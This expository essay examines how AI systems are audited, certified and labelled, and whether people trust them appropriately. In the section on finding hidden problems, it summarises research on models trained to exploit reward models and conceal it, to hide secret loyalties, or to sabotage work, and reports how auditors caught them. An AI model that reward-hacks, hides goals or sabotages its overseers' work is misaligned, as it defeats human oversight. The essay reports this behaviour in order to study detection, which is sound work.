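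Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars their safety stars, builds one such dependence into its grades for driver assistance. These systems steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. The *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2024) gives up to 100 points for how well the car assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged, which includes honest marketing and the ability to steer against the system. Only the lower of the two scores counts, because better assistance makes it easier to stop paying attention. The protocol then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, meaning what the car does in an emergency.

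Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) shows how the rule for combining scores can change a car's grade. The car scored 96.1 for assistance, 30.9 for driver engagement and about 95 for safety backup. It lost points for the name "Autopilot", which suggests full automation, and got 1 point out of 25 for letting the driver share the steering. Its total was about 126, the sum of the engagement and safety backup scores, which earned the grade "Moderate". If the testers had averaged assistance and engagement before adding safety backup, the total would have been about 158 and the grade "Good".

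Even with the cap, excellent emergency braking lifted a car with poor driver engagement above the "Entry" grade. Euro NCAP has since added minimum scores. Under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car with an assistance system must get at least half the points for sharing the steering and at least half for monitoring the driver, or it gets no driver monitoring points in its main star rating.

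### Setting the minimum before the test

Whether a score of 1 for control is tolerable depends on where the system works. It could be acceptable for a robot in a sealed cold store that people never enter while it is running, but not for one that shares an aisle with staff. A risk assessment can settle this before the audit produces any scores.

CertifAIEd does so in four phases. IEEE describes them in its guide for developers.

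1. **Enquiry.** The developer and the assessors agree on what the product does, whom it affects and what the assessment will cover.
2. **Ethics profiling.** They go through 26 ethical values, such as dignity and fairness, and consider how likely the product is to harm each one and how badly. The result determines which of the four sets of criteria apply.
3. **Assessment.** The developer collects evidence for each criterion and compiles it into a document called the Case for Ethics.
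4. **Certification.** A separate certifier reviews the case, reports on each criterion and, if the product passes, issues the mark.

Profiling in effect gives each set of criteria a weight of one or zero, because the set either applies or is dropped. Two products with the same mark may therefore have passed different tests. This is reasonable if their risks differ, but a buyer needs to know which sets applied. The developer also takes part in the profiling and has an interest in keeping the list of criteria short.

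The 2020 report from Bertelsmann Stiftung more clearly separates describing a product from setting requirements for its use. A product's grades stay the same however it is used, but regulators decide which grades each use requires, since the same recommendation software might choose clothing advertisements or decide who gets a medicine. They place each use in one of five classes according to how severe the harm could be and how much people depend on the decision, including whether they can switch to another system or challenge the result. The lowest class needs no rating, class 2 might require at least a B on every value, and the highest class prohibits AI.

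Germany has a voluntary standard that works in a similar way, for AI below the EU's high-risk threshold. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools, the standard draws partly on VDE SPEC 90012. For each criterion, a company rates how much protection its use needs and then grades the system from A to D. A high need requires an A. The system passes only if every criterion reaches its minimum, so good documentation can't make up for weak oversight. Reliability always applies, but a company can drop other values where they are irrelevant, such as non-discrimination in software that balances a power grid. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk. Outside validation is optional, so a company may set the grades its system needs and also decide whether the system meets them.

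A buyer choosing between systems A and B could set floors for some components, then compare the averages of the systems that meet them. If her risk assessment requires a score of at least 3 for control, she excludes system A regardless of its average. For the sealed cold store, she might set no floor for control and choose A for its higher average. Both choices are defensible, provided she decided whether to set a floor before seeing the scores.

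### For and against a single label

The best argument for a single label is that buyers can use it. Few people choosing a car or a chatbot will read six audit reports, and a purchasing department can write "at least a B" into a contract more easily than a page of detection rates. The OECD notes that composite indexes are much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators. Without an official label, buyers may also judge by something worse, such as brand or price.

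*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) derives a single score from the characteristics that users value, instead of using an arbitrary average, and reports that it outperformed averaging on two major sets of trustworthiness tests for language models. This answers the complaint that engineers choose the weights, but it helps less when the people who bear the risk are not the users. The warehouse's managers, for example, may care most about speed, while the packers bear the risk of working near a moving robot.

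The objection to any single score is that strengths in some areas should not make up for certain failures in others. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes a system that scores well overall because it admits uncertainty and cites its sources, yet fails to treat one group of users as credible. Its overall score suggests that everyone can rely on it, even though that group can't. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives a legal example, in which skill with numbers does not make up for a citation that nobody can trace.

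The comparison with energy labels is also weaker than it looks. A refrigerator's label summarises one measurable quantity, electricity use, while a trust label would have to combine an injury rate, a chain of responsibility and the quality of an explanation, which have no common unit. And people can mistake a label for approval. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) criticises the VCIO label because a system doesn't have to meet any prerequisite to get one. A product with five Gs could carry it, just as an inefficient refrigerator carries an energy label.

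These objections count heavily against a single number but much less against a short row of letters. Five or six letters fit on a box, and a buyer can easily spot a G among them. For buyers who also want a single answer, the label can state whether the product met every minimum for a named use, such as "warehouse shared with staff". That is less convenient than one grade for all purposes, but system A could not use excellent documents to make up for missing another minimum.

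## What makes an audit's finding reliable

A buyer who relies on a label also relies on whoever awarded it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) names independence, autonomy, accountability and competence as the qualities an AI auditor needs. An auditor also needs enough access to find a problem, and criteria that other auditors share. Much of the field doesn't meet these conditions yet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI systems as integrated wholes. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, and more than 66 percent of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

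### Enron and the separation of roles

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after investors and analysts questioned its accounts. According to ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*, Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000. Andersen would have put all $52 million at risk by refusing to approve the accounts. It had also advised on some of the arrangements it then audited, so it was often checking its own work.

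ForHumanity draws three rules from the case:

- An auditor may receive no benefit from the auditee except the audit fee.
- A firm that helps a client prepare for an audit may not audit that client.
- A third party must write the audit rules, so that neither auditors nor consultants apply rules of their own.

ForHumanity presents these rules as a paraphrase of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and includes the Act's independence requirements in its licence agreements. The ban on other income is stricter than the Act, which bars auditors from selling clients certain services, such as bookkeeping, but allows some others, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves.

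None of this removes the financial pressure on auditors, because a robot supplier that dislikes a finding can hire a different auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. For the most demanding audits, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

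Some evaluators already refuse payment. METR (2026) took no money from OpenAI for investigating how AI agents came to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. That is a much weaker incentive than Andersen's fees, but the experiments still depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

An unpaid auditor can lack independence too. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) looks at who controls which systems the auditor examines, what questions the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are published. If the supplier picks the 40 robots for the stopwatch test, it can choose ones that will do well, even if it doesn't pay the auditor.

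ForHumanity calls Enron an extreme outlier among thousands of uneventful audits. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues) similarly describes financial audits as trusted except in cases of fraud. Enron is good evidence for separating auditing from consulting, but the uneventful audits are much weaker evidence that auditing works, because an audit that misses a fraud looks like an audit of an honest company until the fraud is discovered.

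### Yearly audits of systems that change monthly

An accountant who examines the accounts for 2025 is checking sales that can no longer change. But a certificate for a loan model is supposed to apply to the decisions the model will make next month, and the model may have changed by then.

Suppose the invented bank updates its model every month and holds a certificate that lasts a year. If each of the eleven updates after the audited version has an independent 5 percent chance of invalidating the finding, the finding has about a 57 percent chance (0.95¹¹) of still holding at the end of the year. ChatGPT changed more drastically in less than a year, moving to a new underlying model and gaining the ability to process and generate images, as Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. An audit standard written for the original product would not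 have covered most of what the later one could do.

ForHumanity's separation rules carry over to AI fairly easily because they concern people and money, but the annual timetable does not. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one no longer holds. For example, the bank's certificate might cover only version 4.2 and loans up to €5,000, so version 4.3 would need at least a new test before anyone relied on it.

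### Auditors with the same blind spots

An auditing firm with no financial ties to a bank may still use an AI agent built on the same language model as the bank's agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that such an auditor will tend to miss the same faults as the bank's agents. They grade independence from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many AI components the auditor shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

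If the system and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 20 percent and no correlation, both miss 4 percent of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12 percent. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. A panel of n auditors is worth only this many independent ones:

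n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, so using different model families doesn't fully solve the problem of shared errors. A person who repeats the most important checks may catch errors that come from the AI judges' shared software, although some faults are hard for both people and AI to find.

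Similar problems arise when the auditee controls the logs used as evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team with a second AI agent and the provider's logs would find only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on values they assumed, so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate for any real company. They also point out that tamper-proof records can be incomplete. In one set of web records they cite, 74 readings stopped at exactly the recording software's size limit.

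### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by what the auditor may examine. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internals, including its weights and the activations it produces as it runs, and can retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as code, training data and internal test results. Interviews with staff also fit this category. The last column of the table applies these categories to the six components, which the paper does not discuss as a set.

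| Access | What it adds | Components it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Tests on chosen inputs, and attempts to provoke failures | Safety, where failures show in the output; stability and comprehension of explanations; what the system itself tells users |
| Model internals | Stronger attacks, retraining to bring out dormant abilities, study of internal processes | Safety, especially hidden abilities; faithfulness of explanations |
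| Documents and staff | Tracing of problems to data and decisions; comparison of claims with records | Accountability; truth of disclosures; most of transparency; the authority and staffing behind control; the safety case |

None of the three is enough for control, because the auditor also has to run drills with the people who operate the system.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of access to a model's internals with the example of a model that flatters its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but can't try every question. An auditor with access to the internals can also train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against flattery than any number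 of even-handed answers. If it succeeds, the model has the information but may not be using it, so the auditor still has to test the model's behaviour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries produce evidence about the specific system, work on any kind of model, and expose less of the company's confidential material. This position is compatible with calls for more access, since a minimum need not be sufficient. In practice, the disagreement is about whether auditors must justify asking for more access or companies must justify refusing it.

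Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements. On-site inspection has a precedent in nuclear oversight, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into facilities. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

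### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage, who works at the auditing institute AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced AI companies. A level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, so a high-level audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

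| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; full safety cases; interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
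| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on the company's statements about what they can't test. They would typically conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

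Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and were unsure whether the two highest levels would be feasible in 2027. Real audits don't always fit the scale. METR's work on Anthropic included staff interviews and internal metrics, which suggest AAL-2, but METR did not have access to the unreleased models.

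The levels would make it harder to present a three-week test as a full inspection. But they measure access and effort more directly than skill, and an incompetent auditor could spend years inside a company without finding anything.

### Can auditors find a hidden problem?

One way to test an auditor's skill is to plant a problem and see whether the auditor finds it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

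Such a test is hard to repeat with human teams, because people who have learned the answer can't take it again. Skill also varies, and there aren't enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI auditor, which can be restarted as often as needed. Single runs found the hidden goal 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to stick to its early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Tools for studying the model's internals and searching its training data were essential, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument. But the researchers had also used this challenge while developing the agent, so it may do worse on a new one.

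In a larger test, however, tools that examined a model's internals did worse overall than the best query-based tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat and 58.0 percent using its best tool. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the internals helped with some models, but one that tried to steer the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

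Access to internals may still be useful, since the agent often failed to use good tools well, and a more capable agent or a human expert might get more out of them. The best query-based tools also need an interface that many customers of a chatbot don't have. The scoring is the more serious limitation for practical auditing. The agent had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. At least nine would normally be wrong, so a real auditor would have to work out which guess, if any, to believe.

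Human review can help make an audit's finding reliable. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher had to identify which of five models Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. An AI auditor first produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models, along with scores and summaries. Within two hours, the researcher correctly classified three of the models as saboteurs and the other two as harmless.

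The AI auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but averaging the scores hid that evidence. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide and the researcher does this job in Anthropic's real audits. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3 percent of the time by coin toss, so this single success is encouraging but far from enough to establish a reliable detection rate.

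### Would a second auditor agree?

If two competent auditors examine the same system and reach opposite findings, a buyer has little reason to rely on either. Studies in which separate human teams audit the same AI system from scratch are hard to find. The closest case may be in New York, where the comptroller's staff found far more potential problems in published hiring audits than the city's reviewers had. Most other evidence comes from narrower tasks, often with AI models as the auditors.

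In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4 percent and GPT-5.2 46.4 percent. If a certificate required a rate below 30 percent, the result would depend on which model did the checking. Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual solutions. All three models agreed on flagging only 22.0 percent of them.

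Agreement rates need a correction for luck. For *Arya Forge* (2026), two reviewers based on the same AI model judged whether each of 200 records was useful for training. They agreed on 86.5 percent. Given how often each used the labels "useful", "not useful" and "uncertain", they would have agreed on about 52.5 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the remaining distance they covered:

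κ = (0.865 − 0.525) ÷ (1 − 0.525) ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.57 for judgments of whether the numbers in the records were correct. A high kappa does not show that the judgments are accurate, because two copies of one model can make the same mistake.

People can disagree just as badly when the question is vague. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), two people with identical instructions judged whether an AI companion's new statement about itself added anything to its earlier ones, and they agreed on 58 of 100 pairs. An AI judge marked 5.8 percent of a larger set as redundant when its instructions were in Japanese and 0.3 percent when they were in English. UK AISI reports that, in tests of software agents, AI judges often disagree with human annotators and cannot yet reliably replace them.

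For these reasons, criteria like the warehouse's half-second limit are preferable, because two people with stopwatches can get nearly the same result. Where a criterion needs judgement, a second auditor could repeat a sample of the work without seeing the first auditor's findings, and the report could include their agreement rate.

### Who sets the criteria and checks the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which already bars certifiers from selling management-system consultancy. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, AI management system certification is a new market that needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff.

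A buyer can therefore ask whether the certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006 as well as whether the company meets ISO/IEC 42001. But ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of management systems, and someone competent to review a bank's risk procedures may not know how to find a hidden objective in its model. Certificates under ISO/IEC 17021-1 also normally run for three years, with at least one check a year, which is infrequent for a model that changes monthly.

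Manheim and colleagues doubt that any fixed standard can stay effective, because new abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, people combine models with new tools, and developers may learn the test questions in advance. They also distrust standards that industry writes for itself. They propose permanent audit standards boards, similar to those in accounting, that would keep revising how auditors examine AI companies. Developers, regulators and affected people would all take part. Brundage and colleagues want a related body that would also inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Falco and colleagues would set up an oversight board for each industry, because a hospital robot and a trading program need different rules.

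AI developers could also capture a board. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies have captured standards and regulation in the pharmaceutical industry, and developers would have an active role on the boards they propose. Frequent revision also makes results harder to compare. ForHumanity values nearly identical criteria every year because people then know what a pass means. A board could partly meet the needs for both revision and comparability by keeping some tests unchanged while it revises others.

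Manheim and colleagues also insist that a company must be able to fail an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the audit report appears, which gets problems fixed sooner. Manheim and colleagues object when a problem is left out of the record because it was fixed. If two of the 40 robots fail to stop and the supplier repairs them that afternoon, a report of 40 passes would conceal that the supplier's maintenance had failed. The auditor should report both the failures and the repairs.

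### Who answers for a wrong certificate

ForHumanity holds that auditors should be liable when they certify compliance that the auditee has not earned and proved. Liability gives the auditor a reason to demand proof even from a client who pays well. But a worker injured by a certified robot may find it hard to hold the auditor liable, because the auditor's contract is with the supplier. The worker would usually claim first against the employer or the supplier.

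Courts have limited what outsiders can recover from auditors. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts when buying its shares. In a case closer to AI certification, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, though it had to act on signs of a problem. The Court left patients' claims for damages to national law. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, since it does not certify that a particular robot stops on time.

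A wrong certificate doesn't prove the auditor was careless. If 10 of a warehouse's 300 robots are faulty and the auditor tests 40 at random, all 40 will pass about 23 percent of the time. A court would have to ask whether 40 was a reasonable sample and whether the certificate disclosed the sample size.

Too much liability could also leave nobody willing to audit risky systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The protection is designed so that injured people don't lose their claims altogether. Auditors who ignore established practice would lose the protection, and an accrediting body could stop them from issuing certificates even if no injured person managed to sue.

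## Whether audited systems are trusted to the right degree

Even a correct certificate does little good if people ignore it, and it can do harm if they read more into it than the auditor found. To learn whether people trust a system to the right degree, researchers ask them about their trust or watch what they do with the system's advice, and the two methods can give quite different results.

### Asking people

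Many studies use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some statements express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and others express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues considered trust and distrust opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. A packer who is confident that a robot will stop, but wary of what its camera records, gets a middling score that describes neither attitude. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski's doctoral dissertation, instead looks for ways to bring both trust and distrust to the level a system warrants.

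The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle developed for robots, distinguishes between kinds of trust. In its original form, people rate how well a robot is described by words about its performance, such as "reliable" and "capable", and words about its morals, such as "ethical" and "sincere". They can answer "does not fit" when a word seems not to apply to the robot, such as "sincere" for a vacuum cleaner.

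Neither questionnaire measures whether the trust rating matches the system's reliability. An average of 6 out of 7 is far too high for a robot that fails to stop one time in ten, but may be about right for one that has never failed. Ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* (Fike and colleagues) reviewed research on AI advice in risky settings and found that a fall in reported trust did not consistently change how much people relied on the system.

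### Watching what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is the reliance rate, the share of decisions in which the user agrees with the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes this measure and a more revealing one, how often users agree with the system when it is wrong.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ann follows it every time. Ben follows 78 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Cara has heard that the system is 80 percent accurate, so she follows it on a random 80 percent of the questions.

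| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected | Reliance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Ben | 78 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 86% | 90 |
| Cara | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 68 |

Ann shows the most trust in the system, but Ben's trust is better calibrated, and he makes half as many mistakes. Cara's reliance rate exactly matches the system's accuracy, but she does worst of all because she trusts it no more when it is right than when it is wrong. Ann can't learn to calibrate her trust as Ben does from an audit report that gives only an overall accuracy of 80 percent, but she might if the report also described the kinds of question on which the system fails.

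Researchers can detect reliance by recording people's answers before and after they see a system's advice. Agreement alone doesn't prove reliance, since a user may have reached the same answer independently. One experiment used this method with robots whose advice was random. According to Lab Manager's *Study shows people place too much trust in AI*, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when a robot disagreed with them. Their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time, and their final choices only about 50 percent. They also grew more confident when a robot agreed with them.

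### What disclosure does to trust

People who disclose that they used AI can lose others' trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by noting that a person had reviewed the AI's work. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

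Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. A firm that discloses therefore loses less trust than one that is caught, but more than one that stays undetected. If disclosure reduces investors' trust by 18 percent and exposure would reduce it by 30 percent (an invented figure), silence loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60 percent. Audits of disclosure can change that calculation by making exposure more likely.

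*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked 130 people about an acquaintance, a human resources manager who had begun to screen job applicants with ChatGPT, and 76 had concerns. Some called the practice unusual, and others thought the manager was shirking her job or being insincere. A further experiment supported the explanation that disclosure first makes the work seem atypical, then makes the person seem less committed and less authentic, and so lowers trust. If so, disclosure may lower trust less as AI use becomes ordinary.

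These experiments measure trust in people who use AI, not in the AI itself. They also measure how far trust fell, but not whether the lower level was better justified. Students are right to trust the marks less if the professor's software grades erratically, but if it grades as well as the professor does, they have penalised the professor for being open about using it.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether trust is accurate, because the researchers knew how good each system was. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, some saw only the systems' accuracy, and one benchmark group saw both the accuracy and the quality of the systems' data.

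Without any disclosure, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Disclosing only accuracy did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when most systems were bad. With full disclosure, people avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and earned around 20 percent less than if they had always delegated.

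### Explanations that persuade too well

Explanations often make a system more convincing without helping people notice when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were, for tasks that included judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites a similar result from clinical decision support, where fuller explanations could increase both trust and over-reliance.

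People may not catch a model's errors even when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

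Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze unaided. This condition probably explains much of the conflict between studies. A highlighted route through a maze is easy to check, whereas a list of the words that influenced an AI's verdict on a review leaves the reader with nearly as much work as before. Even a faithful explanation can lead people to over-rely on the AI if it doesn't make the answer easier to check.

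Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them commit to their own first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interventions reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less than interfaces that let them act quickly. In the paper's own study, 63 people tried an AI assistant for reviewing scientific literature that made them stop at checkpoints. After only a short session, 22 (35 percent) rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5.

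A sense of control can also make people more willing to use a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that how much they could adjust them mattered little. A supplier could therefore persuade hesitant customers to use a product by adding a control that has almost no effect. An auditor who measured only customers' willingness to use the product would mistake this for real control.

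### Do certification labels work?

A label is probably the only part of an audit that most people see. Some experiments find that labels strongly affect trust. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light. The colour stood for how well the product met the EU expert group's seven requirements. Labels closer to green raised trust, the intention to use the product and the price people would pay for it. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust.

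The products did not exist, and Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the label, but it also shows that people will trust a green label even when it reflects nothing about the product. Participants trusted products without a label about as much as those with a yellow one. A maker whose product would get a red label therefore has a good reason not to apply for one, unless the law requires it.

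de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, also found that labels increased trust and the intention to use AI, in three experiments. A label that listed the principles behind it had a stronger effect than a plain one. Seeing a labelled system also lowered people's trust in unlabelled ones. That is a reasonable inference if every maker has applied for the label, but it is unfair to a small company with a safe product and no money for an audit.

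Other results are weaker. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study, found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Of the kinds of seal they discussed, participants most wanted one that verified the system, but they understood that kind least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which reviews earlier work on labels, mentions unfamiliarity as a possible reason for another null result. Pfeuffer explained the label to participants beforehand and showed each of them all three colours, so they very likely understood it. A shopper who sees a single unfamiliar seal on a product may well react less.

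The wording of a label can also affect how people see a system. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" automotive AI. The word did not significantly change how they judged specific driving scenarios, but "trustworthy" made them more inclined to see the AI as benevolent. No audit of a car could confirm benevolence, so "reliable" is the safer word for a certificate.

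Most of these studies stop before anyone uses the product. In an experiment that Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues presented in April 2026, 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a commercial summary of the study, reports that certification raised average trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and made people slightly less vigilant. After people had used the system, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and that disappointment lowered their trust.

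Certification also led users of the unreliable system to accept its correct advice more often. This improved calibration, but only for correct advice. Ann followed all the correct advice too, so an auditor would also need to know how often users of certified systems rejected wrong advice.

### What drives trust overall

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock and colleagues, 2011), the best-known study to pool research on trust in robots, combined 10 correlational studies and 11 experiments. A robot's characteristics, especially its performance, affected trust most. The surroundings had a moderate effect, and there was little evidence that the person's own characteristics mattered. This supports audits that concentrate on how well a machine works. However, the average correlation between trust and the factors studied was only 0.26, so a typical factor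 accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in trust (0.26²).

Kaplan and colleagues later pooled data from 65 articles for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: Meta-Analytic Findings* and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. So two people can respond differently to the same certificate. In Pfeuffer's study, participants who trusted AI more in general reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting products with green labels more and those with red labels less.

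Neither meta-analysis shows whether people trusted the right systems. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence, pooling 106 experiments on decisions and other tasks. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations made no significant difference. Poorly calibrated trust is a likely cause of these losses, since a person who knew exactly when to follow the AI would do no worse than either alone.

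### Whose trust, and in what?

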